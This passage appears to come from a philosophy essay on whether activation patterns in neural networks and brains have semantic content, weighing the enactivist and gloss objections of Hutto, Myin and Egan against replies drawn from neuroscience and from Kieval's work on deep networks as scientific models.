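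Blindsight is good evidence that a state can have content without being conscious, but it doesn't show that a system with no experience at all could have content. The patient D.B. was conscious of many other things, and his unconscious states might have got their content from their connections with conscious ones. We can't find an uncontroversial example of content in a wholly unconscious system, because the two sides disagree about whether such a system can have any.

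### Information without content

Enactivists explain the mind mainly by an organism's activity in its surroundings, with little or no role for internal representations. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, cites Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin among those who deny that content has a role in neuroscientific explanation. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Hutto and Myin argue that information, in the sense of reliable covariation, is not content. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but the rings are neither true nor false. Hutto and Myin think nobody has explained in purely scientific terms how covariation could become content, which they call the "hard problem of content".

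Teleosemanticists try to solve the problem by appealing to functions. Hutto and Myin accept that natural selection can direct an animal's responses at particular things, as a frog's are directed at flies, but they deny that this gives any state of the frog content that could be true or false. A heart that can't pump blood fails at its function without representing anything falsely. So they reject the assumption that a learned function turns an association into something that can be correct or incorrect.

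One reply is that some states vary systematically with the conditions on which success depends, and that other parts of the system use those differences. If the angle of a honeybee's dance is 30 degrees off, for example, the other bees fly 30 degrees off course. Edits to the Othello model's patterns had similarly systematic effects on its moves. Lungs have no states that stand in this relation to the air. This reply is better than saying that a misrepresenting state can fail because of something outside a healthy system, since healthy lungs also fail in a room without oxygen, and they don't misrepresent the air.

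Experiments can show whether a hidden pattern works like a honeybee's dance or like the lungs, but not whether working like the dance is enough for content. An enactivist could accept every result and still reserve the word "content" for states that are true or false in the way that sentences are. Much of the disagreement would then be about how demanding a notion of correctness to use. Most work on animal signals uses a less demanding notion, under which the dance is incorrect if there is no nectar in the direction it indicates.

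Hutto and Myin do accept that content exists, but they think it arises with language and with social practices in which people correct one another. Language models are an awkward case for this view because their training text comes from those practices, and people correct the models' answers in later training. Researchers can't tell by probing a hidden layer whether a model trained this way takes part in such a practice or only learns from its products.

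### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan's objection is more modest, since she doesn't mind if scientists talk about content. Heemskerk reconstructs her argument as follows. Content helps explain a capacity only if it belongs to the "theory proper", the part of a scientific theory that does the explaining. It belongs there only if it is essential, meaning that scientists identify a system's states partly by their content, and if a privileged natural relation, rather than the scientists' convenience, determines what the content is. Egan thinks content meets neither condition and is instead a "gloss" on the theory. In her view, scientists identify states by the mathematical functions they compute, and choose contents that make their work easy to follow. For example, a neuroscientist may say that a state represents faces when it correlates equally well with two dots above a curved line.

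Egan's theory proper contains the mathematical function, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and facts about what the internal states reliably correlate with in normal conditions. For a trained network, that includes the weights and the learned associations. She can therefore accept that a pattern is rich, reliable and important to the output, but she rejects the inference from these facts to a content that helps explain what the network does.

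The photograph network put 27 shadows in the "person" cluster because their pixels affected it in much the same way as those of people in its training photographs. This explains the output without mentioning content, which is why the challenge is serious. A teleosemanticist would add that the output was an error because the presence of people in front of a camera had determined the training labels. Egan could include that history in her explanation and ask what content adds to it. A reasonable answer is that content identifies what many separate facts about pixels, weights and labels have in common. We can use it to predict, without knowing any of the weights, that the network will do better on clearly lit people than on person-shaped shadows. But this makes content a useful summary, which is close to what Egan means by a gloss, so the answer needs some evidence that the network itself constrains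 the summary.

Heemskerk accepts Egan's two requirements and argues that a study of face recognition by Le Chang and Doris Tsao (2017) meets them. Chang and Tsao recorded from cells in macaques' brains while the animals looked at pictures of faces. Each cell's activity followed a face's position along one axis of a space of faces, and hardly changed when the face varied at right angles to that axis. The researchers could also reconstruct the faces from the activity of about 200 cells. According to Heemskerk, the study identifies states by their contents, and these contents are determined by what the system can discriminate and decode, not by what readers will find intuitive.

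This is a good answer to the charge that scientists choose contents freely, because a cell that follows one axis can't represent just anything they find convenient. But the same recordings fit both the view that the cells represent faces and the view that they represent face-like images, so scientists still have some choice. To meet Egan's standard for a hidden layer, researchers would need to show that changing the proposed content would change what the network does or how it does it. They could test this for broad alternatives, such as a disc and a player's turn, but not for descriptions that always apply to the same things.

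Without some theory, experiments can't settle whether activation patterns have semantic content. According to Artiga and Martínez's *Editors' introduction* (2025) to a journal issue on representation, Zoe Drayson argues that whether someone has observed or manipulated a representation depends on theoretical assumptions. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, John Krakauer and William Ramsey make the related point that explanations in neuroscience citing mere "causal mediators" can be as good as those citing representations, and that evidence that a state is a representation should include how higher-level computations use it.

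These doubts apply to brains as well as to networks. Shea, who thinks representations have real explanatory value, says his kind of account applies equally to both. Anyone who treats a hidden layer's content as a gloss should therefore either say the same about neurons or explain the difference.

### Representation learning and scientific models

Engineers call it "representation learning" when a network learns to transform its input into a form that makes a task easier. The success of this process can look like direct evidence that hidden layers have content. But networks can do it with inputs that aren't about anything. Suppose a network has to compute "p or q but not both", and that training produces one hidden unit that is active if at least one input is 1, and another that is active only if both are:

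| Inputs p and q | Hidden pattern | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |

The task was impossible for a single output unit, but with the hidden layer, that unit only has to subtract the second hidden activation from the first. This is a good representation in the engineers' sense, even though p and q don't stand for anything.

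In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, the philosopher Phillip Kieval (2026) questions whether the success of deep learning shows that networks represent the things scientists use them to study. His main claim is about scientific models. He uses "scientific representation" for something that lets people draw justified conclusions about a target by reasoning about a model. Someone can measure the distance between two churches on a map and work out how far apart the real churches are, because each part of the map stands for part of the town. Scientists who use a general-purpose deep network don't usually interpret its parts this way. They take its prediction and apply it to the world.

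Kieval concludes that such networks aren't scientific representations on theories that require users to match parts of a model with parts of its target. Some looser theories could include them, but he worries that almost any inference from one thing to another would then count as representation. He thinks networks are better candidates when scientists build in knowledge of the subject. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is designed so that its estimated distances obey a basic rule of geometry: if one amino acid is 3 units from a second, and the second is 4 from a third, the first and third can't be more than 7 apart. Such constraints give scientists some reason to think that what the network learns follows real structure, even if they can't interpret it.

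None of this implies that the network's hidden states lack content. Kieval himself describes trained networks as having internal representations, and says that the network, rather than any human, uses them. He also sets aside networks that scientists use as models of the mind. Whether something represents the world to people is a separate question from whether it has original content. A paper map represents a town for its readers without having original content, and a hidden pattern in a weather model might be about a storm even if no meteorologist could find or interpret it.

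*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) also distinguishes a relational sense of "representation" from a functional one, and applies the functional sense to activation patterns in networks and brains. Sprevak and Fallon report that, according to Nina Poth and Annika Schuster, AI researchers' concept of representation differs fundamentally from the concepts used in cognitive science and scientific modelling in how it treats content, misrepresentation and use.

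Kieval's argument therefore doesn't contradict any premise of the association view. It opposes inferring from a network's success alone that the network represents its subject. He says that probes and interventions can't answer his question, which is whether people can reason with the network as a model, because they show what information the network uses. But researchers need to know what information the network uses to determine what its hidden states are about.
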